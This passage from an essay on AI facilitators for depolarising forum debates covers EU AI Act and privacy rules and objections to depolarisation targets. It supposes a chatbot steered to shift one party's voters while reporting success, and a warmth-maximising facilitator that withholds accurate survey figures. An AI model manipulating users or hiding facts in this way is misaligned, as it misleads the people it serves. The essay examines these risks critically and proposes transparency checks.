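Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits purposefully manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and impair their ability to make informed decisions. It is unclear whether changing someone's mind in a forum debate would qualify, but false identities and secret profiling would be harder to defend than a labelled facilitator. A separate article, due to apply from August 2026, requires providers to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also has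 exemptions for research, so a team with European participants would need legal advice.

Data protection law can apply even to experiments without deception. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the apparent profiling of Reddit users, although she had not opened a formal investigation when Swissinfo spoke to her. The facilitator trial can avoid this problem by asking members for their party in a survey instead of inferring it. In the United States, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research cites a Minnesota law with transparency provisions for experiments on social media users. Such rules change often, and a trial on several platforms has to meet all of them.

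### Objections to depolarisation as a goal

Even if a forum consents to a trial, the trial's goal may be questionable, because some disagreements should not end in moderation. In the United States of the 1850s, a chatbot that moved everyone towards the midpoint on slavery would have made abolitionists more willing to accept slavery. When one side has the facts right, moving its members towards the other side also makes their beliefs less accurate.

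The midpoint also depends on who writes the question. Walter's chatbot moved people towards keeping support for Ukraine at its current level, so "moderate" meant agreeing with existing policy. Suppose a country admits one million immigrants a year and a voter would prefer 1.5 million. A depolarising chatbot would try to persuade her to accept one million if the scale ran from zero to two million, but two million if it ran from zero to four million. Using the public's average opinion instead of the midpoint would remove this problem but treat the majority as right by definition.

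Whoever sets the target for depolarisation holds political power, even if the target looks technical. A chatbot's owner who prefers one party could choose issues on which moderating opinion mainly means changing the views of the other party's voters, and still truthfully report that polarisation fell. Publishing the chatbot's instructions and the results for each party would make this easier to detect.

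A facilitator that treats all anger as a fault can favour one side. In a debate about deportation, members whose families are affected have more reason to be angry, so the facilitator will correct them more often than members for whom the issue is abstract. It should be able to tell an insult from a furious account of what a policy has done to someone, and researchers can check this in a pilot.

Supporters of depolarisation can reply that reducing hostility need not change opinions, since two people can stop believing that the other is evil and remain completely opposed on abortion. The AI that suggested more considerate wording in conversations about gun laws increased respect between opponents without changing their views on guns. A facilitator that does the same does not need to take a position on immigration or decide where the midpoint between the two sides lies.

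This answers the objection about the midpoint, but warmth is not a neutral target either, since people may dislike a party for its policies. Accurate information can also make people colder towards the other side. Suppose a member thinks that 10% of the other party's voters would excuse a candidate who ignored a court ruling, but a survey puts the figure at 30%. A facilitator told to increase warmth would do better to withhold the survey figure, while one told to correct false claims about voters would post it.

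The second set of instructions is easier to defend to both parties, as long as the facilitator corrects errors in either direction. The researchers would still measure warmth, but the facilitator would not aim to increase it. It might reduce hostility less than a facilitator that chose facts for their effect, but members could check its posts against rules they had agreed to and vote to remove it if it broke them.
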